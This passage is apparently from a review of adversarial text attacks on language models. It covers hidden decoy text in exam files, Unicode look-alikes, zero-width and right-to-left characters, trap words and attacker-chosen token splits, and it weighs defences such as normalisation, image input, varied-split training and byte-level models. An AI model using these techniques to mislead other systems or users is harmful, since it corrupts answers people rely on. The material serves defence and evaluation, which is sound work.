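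Other details in the Integrity Shield paper also call for caution. The abstract gives the number of exams as 30, but the limitations section gives it as ten, and a single run on either number of exams couldn't produce a rate such as 93.6%. In the paper's worked example, the researchers count it as a success that the lighter version of the system leads all four models to answer B, even though B is the correct answer.

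In the DoPE results, Sonnet and Opus have identical blocking rates in all 15 combinations of method and question type. The two models may share the software that processes uploaded files, or the paper may report one set of results twice. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The large effect is still plausible, since a model that receives only the wrong text can't answer the right question.

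#### Human ratings

DoPE has better evidence on appearance. Twelve graduate students compared 120 pairs of clean and altered documents without knowing which was which. They rated readability, meaning, normal appearance and usability above 6.2 out of 7 on average. When asked to pick out the altered document, they were right 51.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the pages look identical to readers, even those looking for a change.

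An unchanged appearance does not help students who use a screen reader. If the screen reader uses the same extracted text as the model, it will read out the decoy. DoPE nevertheless says that its method should not interfere with screen readers, and it advises teachers to consult disability services. Integrity Shield lists screen readers among the things its evaluation did not cover.

A blind student could then answer every decoy correctly, get the real questions wrong and appear to have cheated. DoPE scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the decoy, averages the scores with some allowance for length, and flags the submission if the average reaches 0.6. On a test of 20 equally weighted multiple-choice questions, 12 decoy answers would be enough to flag the student.

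The researchers recommend giving students who need adjustments an equally protected version that someone has checked for accessibility. But if that version contains the real question in a form that a screen reader can use, a chatbot may be able to extract it too. If the real question isn't available in that form, a student who relies on a screen reader can't take the exam. A separate unprotected file would let the student take it, but the file could circulate, and the student would have to disclose a disability to get it.

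### Should teachers use it?

The best argument for altered questions is that the alternative, software that detects AI-written text, is often worse. Shekhar and colleagues cite a study in which such software wrongly flagged 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. When a question makes the chatbot fail, no one has to judge a student's style or make an accusation. Altered questions also give students a reason to check a chatbot's answer before they hand it in, which Salim and colleagues see as the main benefit.

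That argument supports deterrence but not DoPE's second purpose, catching students. DoPE wrongly flags 8.7% of honest submissions. Shekhar and colleagues mention that Vanderbilt University switched off a detector because even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 750 wrongful accusations for 75,000 papers. At 8.7%, the same number of honest papers would produce more than 6,500. In a class of 100 where 20 students copied, DoPE would flag about 18 of them and 7 of the other 80, so more than a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent. The researchers reject automatic penalties and want a teacher to review each case, but an innocent student would still have to explain a suspicious set of answers.

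Hidden changes can also damage trust. A student who pastes a question into a translator, or asks a chatbot to explain a term where the rules allow it, may get help with a different question and never learn why. Shekhar and colleagues recommend telling students beforehand that an exam file may contain hidden marks. This is fairer, but students who want to cheat will then know not to upload the file.

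Students can easily evade these attacks. A screenshot avoids most of the hidden text, because a model that accepts images receives the same page the student sees. Retyping removes all of it. In a test with 15 people, retyping a 20-question exam took about 18 minutes, and one student could then send the clean text to the whole class. A short homework question takes about a minute to type.

For now, altered text mainly stops students who copy without thinking. It does little to stop those who know about screenshots, and it creates problems for some honest students who depend on the text behind the page. That may be acceptable for homework that counts for little, if every student can get a clean copy on request without giving a reason. It is much harder to justify in an exam, where one misread question can affect a grade. Alexander and colleagues mention two options that do not require altered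 text, allowing AI in the course or giving more weight to work done in class.

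## Defences and what they cost

Software can clean a question before the tokeniser splits it, or render it as an image to bypass the tokeniser. Developers can train a model on unusual token splits, or build one that reads bytes instead of tokens. If these defences fail, warning the user about an unusual character can still help.

### Cleaning the text

#### Unicode normalisation

*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) defines four ways to normalise text, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as Ç stored as one code point or as C plus a combining cedilla, represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility-equivalent characters, such as a full-width 7 and an ordinary 7, are variants of the same character that may look different. NFC and NFD normalise only canonical equivalents, while NFKC and NFKD normalise both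 kinds.

NFKC normalisation turns a full-width 7 into an ordinary one. It doesn't change Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats that as a separate letter from Latin a. It also leaves zero-width spaces in place.

The same rules can damage mathematics. NFKC turns i⁹ into i9 and ¼ into 1/4, so 7¼ becomes 71/4. In the series exercise that Alexander and colleagues altered, the last term, 1/2ⁿ, would become 1/2n. Mathematicians also use different styles of the letter H with different meanings, and NFKC turns them all into a plain H. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, and compares it to changing capitals to lower case, which helps in some contexts and loses information in others.

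#### The table of confusable characters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) includes a table that gives look-alikes a common representative. Cyrillic с and Coptic ⲥ, for example, both map to Latin c. To find out whether two strings look alike, a program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" for each and checks whether the skeletons match. In outline, it does the following:

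1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.
2. Separate accents from their letters.
3. Delete characters that normally display as nothing.
4. Replace each remaining character with its representative from the table.

The first step deals with the right-to-left override, which defeats BERT's cleaning step. The program puts the stored letters "lapyap" back into the displayed order, "paypal", before deleting the override. Of the six edits to "paypal" described earlier, the skeleton undoes four: the Cyrillic а, the zero-width space, the variation selector and the override. It keeps the combining accent, which people can see, and the stray letter that came with the backspace.

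However, the Unicode Consortium designed skeletons for comparing names such as web addresses. It says they are not meant for display and can change between versions of Unicode. In its own example, the digit 1 becomes the letter l. In a Russian question, the conversion would turn сор ("litter") into the English word "cop".

#### One question, three cleaning steps

Suppose the displayed question is "What is 7 + 11²?", to which the answer is 128. An attacker uses a Cyrillic а in "What", a full-width 7, and a zero-width space (ZWSP) between the two 1s. A program then applies three cleaning steps in turn, including only the replacement step from the skeleton method:

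| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| After the attack | Whаt is ７ + 1[ZWSP]1²? |
| After NFKC | Whаt is 7 + 1[ZWSP]12? |
| After replacing look-alikes | What is 7 + l[ZWSP]l2? |
| After deleting invisible characters | What is 7 + ll2? |

The program has removed all three of the attacker's edits, but the question is now wrong. NFKC turned the exponent into an ordinary digit, and the table turned the 1s into the letter l. A model that reads the two l's as 1s will calculate 7 + 112 and answer 119.

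A more careful program could restore the question exactly by converting only the full-width characters, using the table only in words that mix writing systems, and deleting invisible characters only where they have no function.

The second of these rules can use a test from the same standard, which checks whether all the characters can belong to a single script (writing system). Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script. "Whаt" fails because no script contains both its Latin letters and the Cyrillic а, so the program would replace the а.

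The test also flags some legitimate text, such as the physicist's Δt, which combines a Greek letter with a Latin one. It misses a Cyrillic б in place of the 6 in "6 people", because the б stands alone and so counts as a word in a single script. It also misses "ѕсоре", which looks like the English "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic. A program could search for such words too, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this would flag many legitimate ones, since so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike.

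#### Invisible characters that people need

Some languages need invisible characters, so deleting them can change the meaning of a question. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, a Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without a non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner to look right. Many emoji are also made of several emoji linked by joiners, so deleting the joiners can turn a picture of a family into a row of separate people.

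The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends that systems which allow zero-width joiners and non-joiners in names allow them only in certain positions. A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either character may appear in some consonant clusters of Indian scripts. Neither case occurs in English words, so a program that followed the rule would delete every joiner and non-joiner inside them. The rule is too loose for Tamil, where only one specific sequence needs such a character but the rule also allows others, most of which look the same with or without it.

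The Intel researchers wrote a sanitiser for attacks they already knew, and it removed nearly all the loss from Unicode edits. Cleaning can't correct trap words such as "movestable", because they contain only ordinary letters, which all four Unicode normalisation forms leave unchanged. It's also unclear how much cleaning would have helped against the homework attack, since Alexander and colleagues don't list the look-alike characters they used.

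### Reading the text as an image

If a font draws Cyrillic а and Latin a identically, swapping one for the other doesn't change a picture of the text. SeeTok, the system described in *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025), uses this idea to replace the tokeniser at the input. It draws the question as a long strip of small type and cuts the strip into squares. The image-reading part of an existing model turns the squares into vectors, which take the place of token embeddings. The model still writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

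The researchers mainly used Qwen2.5-VL 3B, an open model that accepts both text and images. It could already read words in pictures but was poor at following instructions written in them, so they trained it further on 658,000 examples with the instructions drawn as images. These are its scores in per cent:

| Test | Text input | Image input, before training | Image input, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
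| TriviaQA (trivia) | 41.9 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| NQ (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 29.3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| PopQA (facts) | 24.6 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 61.9 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 28.8 | 25.2 | 44.4 |

Text input averages 37.3% and trained image input 37.8%, and Xing and colleagues conclude that SeeTok matches ordinary tokenisation. But the averages are close only because of a large gain on the sentiment test. Without that test, text input averages 39.4% and image input 36.1%. For exam questions, the loss of more than nine points on MMLU matters most. The researchers attribute it to the model having learned much less knowledge from pictures of text than from ordinary text, and the score rose with more training examples.

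#### Results on damaged text

To test robustness, the researchers damaged the MMLU questions in three ways. They shuffled, inserted and deleted characters, replaced letters with similar-looking ones such as ê for e, and swapped or deleted words. Accuracy fell less with image input than with text input for every kind and level of damage, and the gap widened as the damage increased.

Text input starts more than nine points ahead of image input on clean questions, so it can lose nine points more and still score slightly higher on damaged ones. For someone choosing between the two, the scores on damaged questions matter more than how far each score falls.

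The accented letters in this test are also easier to see than the look-alikes in a typical attack, and the researchers did not test exact copies or invisible characters. Image input should do even better against those, because the picture can be identical to one of the clean text, provided the program that draws it displays every character as a normal screen would. The image test by Boucher and colleagues supports this expectation.

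#### New errors

Image reading also has weaknesses. Xing and colleagues compared how similar damaged sentences were to the originals when read as text and as images. The sentence "She sipped her coffee slowly, savoring the rich aroma and warmth" became "She sipped her java slowly, the rich people warmth and." The similarity was 0.61 for text and 0.86 for images. They present the higher score as a strength, but the damaged sentence no longer makes sense. A method that barely registers such a change might also miss the difference between a 3 and an 8, which is only a few dots in small type.

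Spelling remains difficult with image input. Accuracy rose from 58.0% with text to 65.0% with SeeTok at counting letters, but only from 10.9% to 12.5% at unscrambling words. Image input also hides differences that sometimes matter. If a user asks whether a web address is genuine, a model that sees only the picture can't detect a Cyrillic а in "paypal".

On TriviaQA, SeeTok used less than a quarter of the input tokens that the same model needed with text input, and about 70% less computation. Changing the font to Arial or Georgia had almost no effect on its scores. But the picture must show what the reader sees, so the doctored exam files described earlier would need a screenshot of the page, not a picture drawn from the stored text.

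### Training on varied splits

Developers can also prepare a model for broken words by showing it the same text split in many ways. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested several ways to produce these splits.

The simplest method, an existing one called StochasTok, picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller vocabulary entries, and repeats this on the result. It can't produce every possible split. For example, if the vocabulary contains "re", "vol", "ution" and "revolution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution, because both ways of doing so require a missing entry. It also produces some splits more often than others.

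The researchers designed two alternatives. StochasTok-Uni sets how many times to split each token, then picks with equal probability among all valid ways to split it that many times. Uniform-K does the same for the whole text at once, so its pieces can cross the original token boundaries. A third option, Uniform, picks among all valid splits of the text without fixing the number of pieces.

#### Fine-tuning results

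The main experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. The researchers trained small add-on matrices for the model on 10,000 questions, each split into tokens in 10 random ways. They then tested the model on 500 questions, first with the normal splits and then with splits drawn at random from all valid ones.

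| Splits used in training | Extra splits per token | Accuracy, normal splits | Change with random splits, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0% | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 1 | 95.0% | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

Even one extra split per ten tokens removed more than half the loss, and accuracy with normal splits hardly changed. With one extra split per token, the loss almost disappeared, and two of the methods did slightly better on random splits than on normal ones. This may be because finer splits expose the letters, as Zheng and colleagues found when they split text into single characters for a counting task. If so, questions about spelling are an unusually favourable test, and a homework question about probability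 may benefit less.

#### Splits chosen by an attacker

Random splits are milder than those an attacker would choose. The researchers therefore used a search method from earlier work by Geh and colleagues. For each answer option c, the model gives a score z_c(v), the probability of that answer when the question has the split v. If y is the right answer, the search tries to maximise

max over c ≠ y of z_c(v) − z_y(v)

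This is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong answer over the right one. The search starts from the normal split, tries nearby splits, moves to the one with the largest lead, and repeats until it finds no improvement or reaches its limit.

The search cut the normally trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. After training with Uniform-K, the model still answered 69.6% correctly under the search, a loss of about 25 points.

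The researchers attribute the improvement to more even sampling, but their follow-up tests suggest that reaching more splits matters more. When they extended StochasTok to reach more splits, it held up better against stronger searches, even though its choices were still uneven. When they evened out the choices without adding new splits, they found no significant benefit.

This search requires the model's probabilities and direct control of its tokens. A service that receives tokens from outside can defeat it more simply than by training the model, by converting the tokens back to text and retokenising it, which always gives the normal split. Training is more useful for words that split in unusual places because of a typo or a stray character, since retokenising doesn't repair those.

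#### Other ways to use varied splits

Steger and colleagues also trained a model with 50 million parameters from scratch, and the drawbacks were clearer there. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training with an average of one extra split for every two tokens raised perplexity on normally split text from 29.8 to 53.1. On text with the extra splits, perplexity fell from 474.7 to 30.3. The model had learned to predict odd splits as well as read them, which made it worse at predicting normal text. Fine-tuning avoids this problem if the questions have odd splits but the answers keep their normal tokens.

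The small model was also tested on TokSuite, by Altıntaş and colleagues, which includes altered characters. With normal splits, the varied training lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on typing errors with neighbouring keys, but fell from 35.1% to 24.3% on web searches. Judging by the percentages, these two sets probably have only about 40 questions each, so each change is only a few answers.

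A less demanding option leaves the model unchanged and puts a few solved examples, split into tokens in unusual ways, before the question. With 10 spelling examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 81.8% of randomly split questions correctly, compared with 70.3% when the examples had normal splits. Gains on general knowledge and reasoning were much smaller, mostly a few percentage points. When an attacker searched for splits that cause wrong answers, five unusually split examples raised accuracy on the spelling questions from 18.8% to about 50%. The researchers call this mild robustness, which seems to understate the improvement.

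#### What the theorem covers

The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how far the model's output can move when an attacker changes at most k tokens:

γ = √2 ‖W‖ (d/(d−1))² C₁ C₂ √k

The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1. Replacing a token moves that 1, which changes the column by a distance of √2, so k replacements change the whole input by at most √(2k). The embedding matrix W can stretch this difference by a factor of at most its norm, ‖W‖. The rest of the model can stretch it further by a factor of at most (d/(d−1))²C₁C₂, where d is the length of an embedding and C₁ and C₂ depend on the model's weights. Multiplying √(2k) by these two factors gives the limit γ, which doubles when k quadruples.

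The theorem covers a one-layer model, but even the researchers' smallest model has eight layers. The theorem also assumes that the embeddings are bounded and that certain steps in the model never amplify differences. Its proof counts replaced tokens, but a split adds a token and shifts every later one, so the count can be much too low for this attack.

The formula has no term for the training method. Training on varied splits would lower γ only if it made the weights smaller, and the researchers don't show that it does. They do report that hidden states for odd and normal splits of common words became more alike after such training, especially in later layers. That measurement and the accuracy figures are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

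None of these experiments trained the model on look-alike characters, and adding altered text to the training data gave the Intel researchers little protection against Unicode edits.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model receives the bytes of the text directly, without the merging step of byte-level BPE.

Reading bytes instead of tokens does not make two look-alike characters equivalent to a model. The characters have no bytes in common, the model has a separate embedding for each byte value, and the byte values don't encode shape. The model has to learn the connection from texts in which one character stands in for the other, just as a model with a tokeniser does.

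However, the damage to a longer word is smaller. If someone puts one Cyrillic а into "paypal", five of the six original bytes remain in order, whereas the toy tokeniser described earlier lost the token "pay" after the same edit. A byte-level model can therefore use more of the familiar spelling to work out the word. This advantage disappears when the look-alike replaces a single-digit number, because none of the original bytes are left. A zero-width space also remains in the input, as three extra bytes.

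Trap words should cause less trouble, since the model has no vocabulary entry for "stable" that could include the s from "moves". But the space is still missing, so "carbonnets" remains ambiguous.

The main drawback of treating each character or byte as a token is longer input. Xing and colleagues point out that this greatly increases memory use and computation. The average homework question, at 173 characters, would need at least 173 tokens, compared with about 43 if an ordinary token covers about four characters. Attention compares pairs of positions, so four times the length means about 16 times as many comparisons. Byte-level input is even longer in languages that need two or three bytes per character.

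Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) reduces this cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length, so that its large model processes patches instead of single bytes. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where the prediction becomes uncertain. No fixed vocabulary determines the patch boundaries, but an unexpected character can still move them. The two look-alikes also still have different bytes. How often such a model recovers the intended character depends on its training, and only tests with altered questions can measure it.

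### Flagging odd characters

A model that can't identify a character could say so and ask what it means. The user would have to reply, but would not get a confident answer to a question they didn't ask. In the series exercise, ChatGPT mentioned a display problem but then guessed instead of asking.

Defenders have little reason to rely on models to detect such problems unaided. The chat model that Zheng and colleagues tested could barely distinguish a misspelled word from an oddly split one. A model may also have already replaced the character in its hidden states with the expected one, which would leave no error for it to detect.

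A separate program can warn users about lookalike characters more reliably than the model can, because it can inspect the code points. It could warn the user that the 6 in the question is a Cyrillic letter and prompt them to confirm whether they meant the digit. The Unicode Consortium recommends similar warnings elsewhere, such as a wavy underline beneath a suspicious address in an email program. A browser can take the rest of the address into account, warning about a Cyrillic imitation of "circle" in an address ending in .com but not in one ending in the Russian .рф.

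A warning leaves the text intact, so unlike cleaning, it can't damage a formula or a Persian word. The drawback is false alarms. A chatbot that questioned every Δt would annoy physics students, who would soon ignore its warnings. A sensible compromise is for the chatbot to repair a Cyrillic letter inside an English word automatically and ask the user only about a character that stands alone, especially where a number would make sense.

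### Which defence answers which attack

| Attack | Most suitable defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width characters | Convert them, but leave exponents and fractions alone | Follows from the Unicode rules |
| Look-alike inside a word | Use the table of confusable characters in words that mix scripts | The Intel sanitiser worked well with broader rules |
| Look-alike in place of a digit | Warn the user, or read the displayed page as an image | No direct test |
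| Zero-width space | Delete it where it has no function | The Intel sanitiser removed it successfully |
| Right-to-left override | Restore the displayed order before deleting it, or read an image | Boucher and colleagues stopped all such attacks with images |
| Stray letter and backspace | Read an image | Boucher and colleagues stopped all such attacks with images |
| Trap word | Possibly train on varied splits or use a byte-level model | No direct test |
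| Odd tokens sent directly to the model | Turn them back into text and split it again, or train on varied splits | Splitting again always works; Steger and colleagues measured the effect of training |

Careful text cleaning is the best first defence for a chatbot that receives typed or pasted questions, because it requires few resources and no new model. The program can give a warning when it finds characters it can't safely repair. Trap words need a different solution. In Chinese, they can occur in correctly written text, where a cleaning program has nothing to correct.
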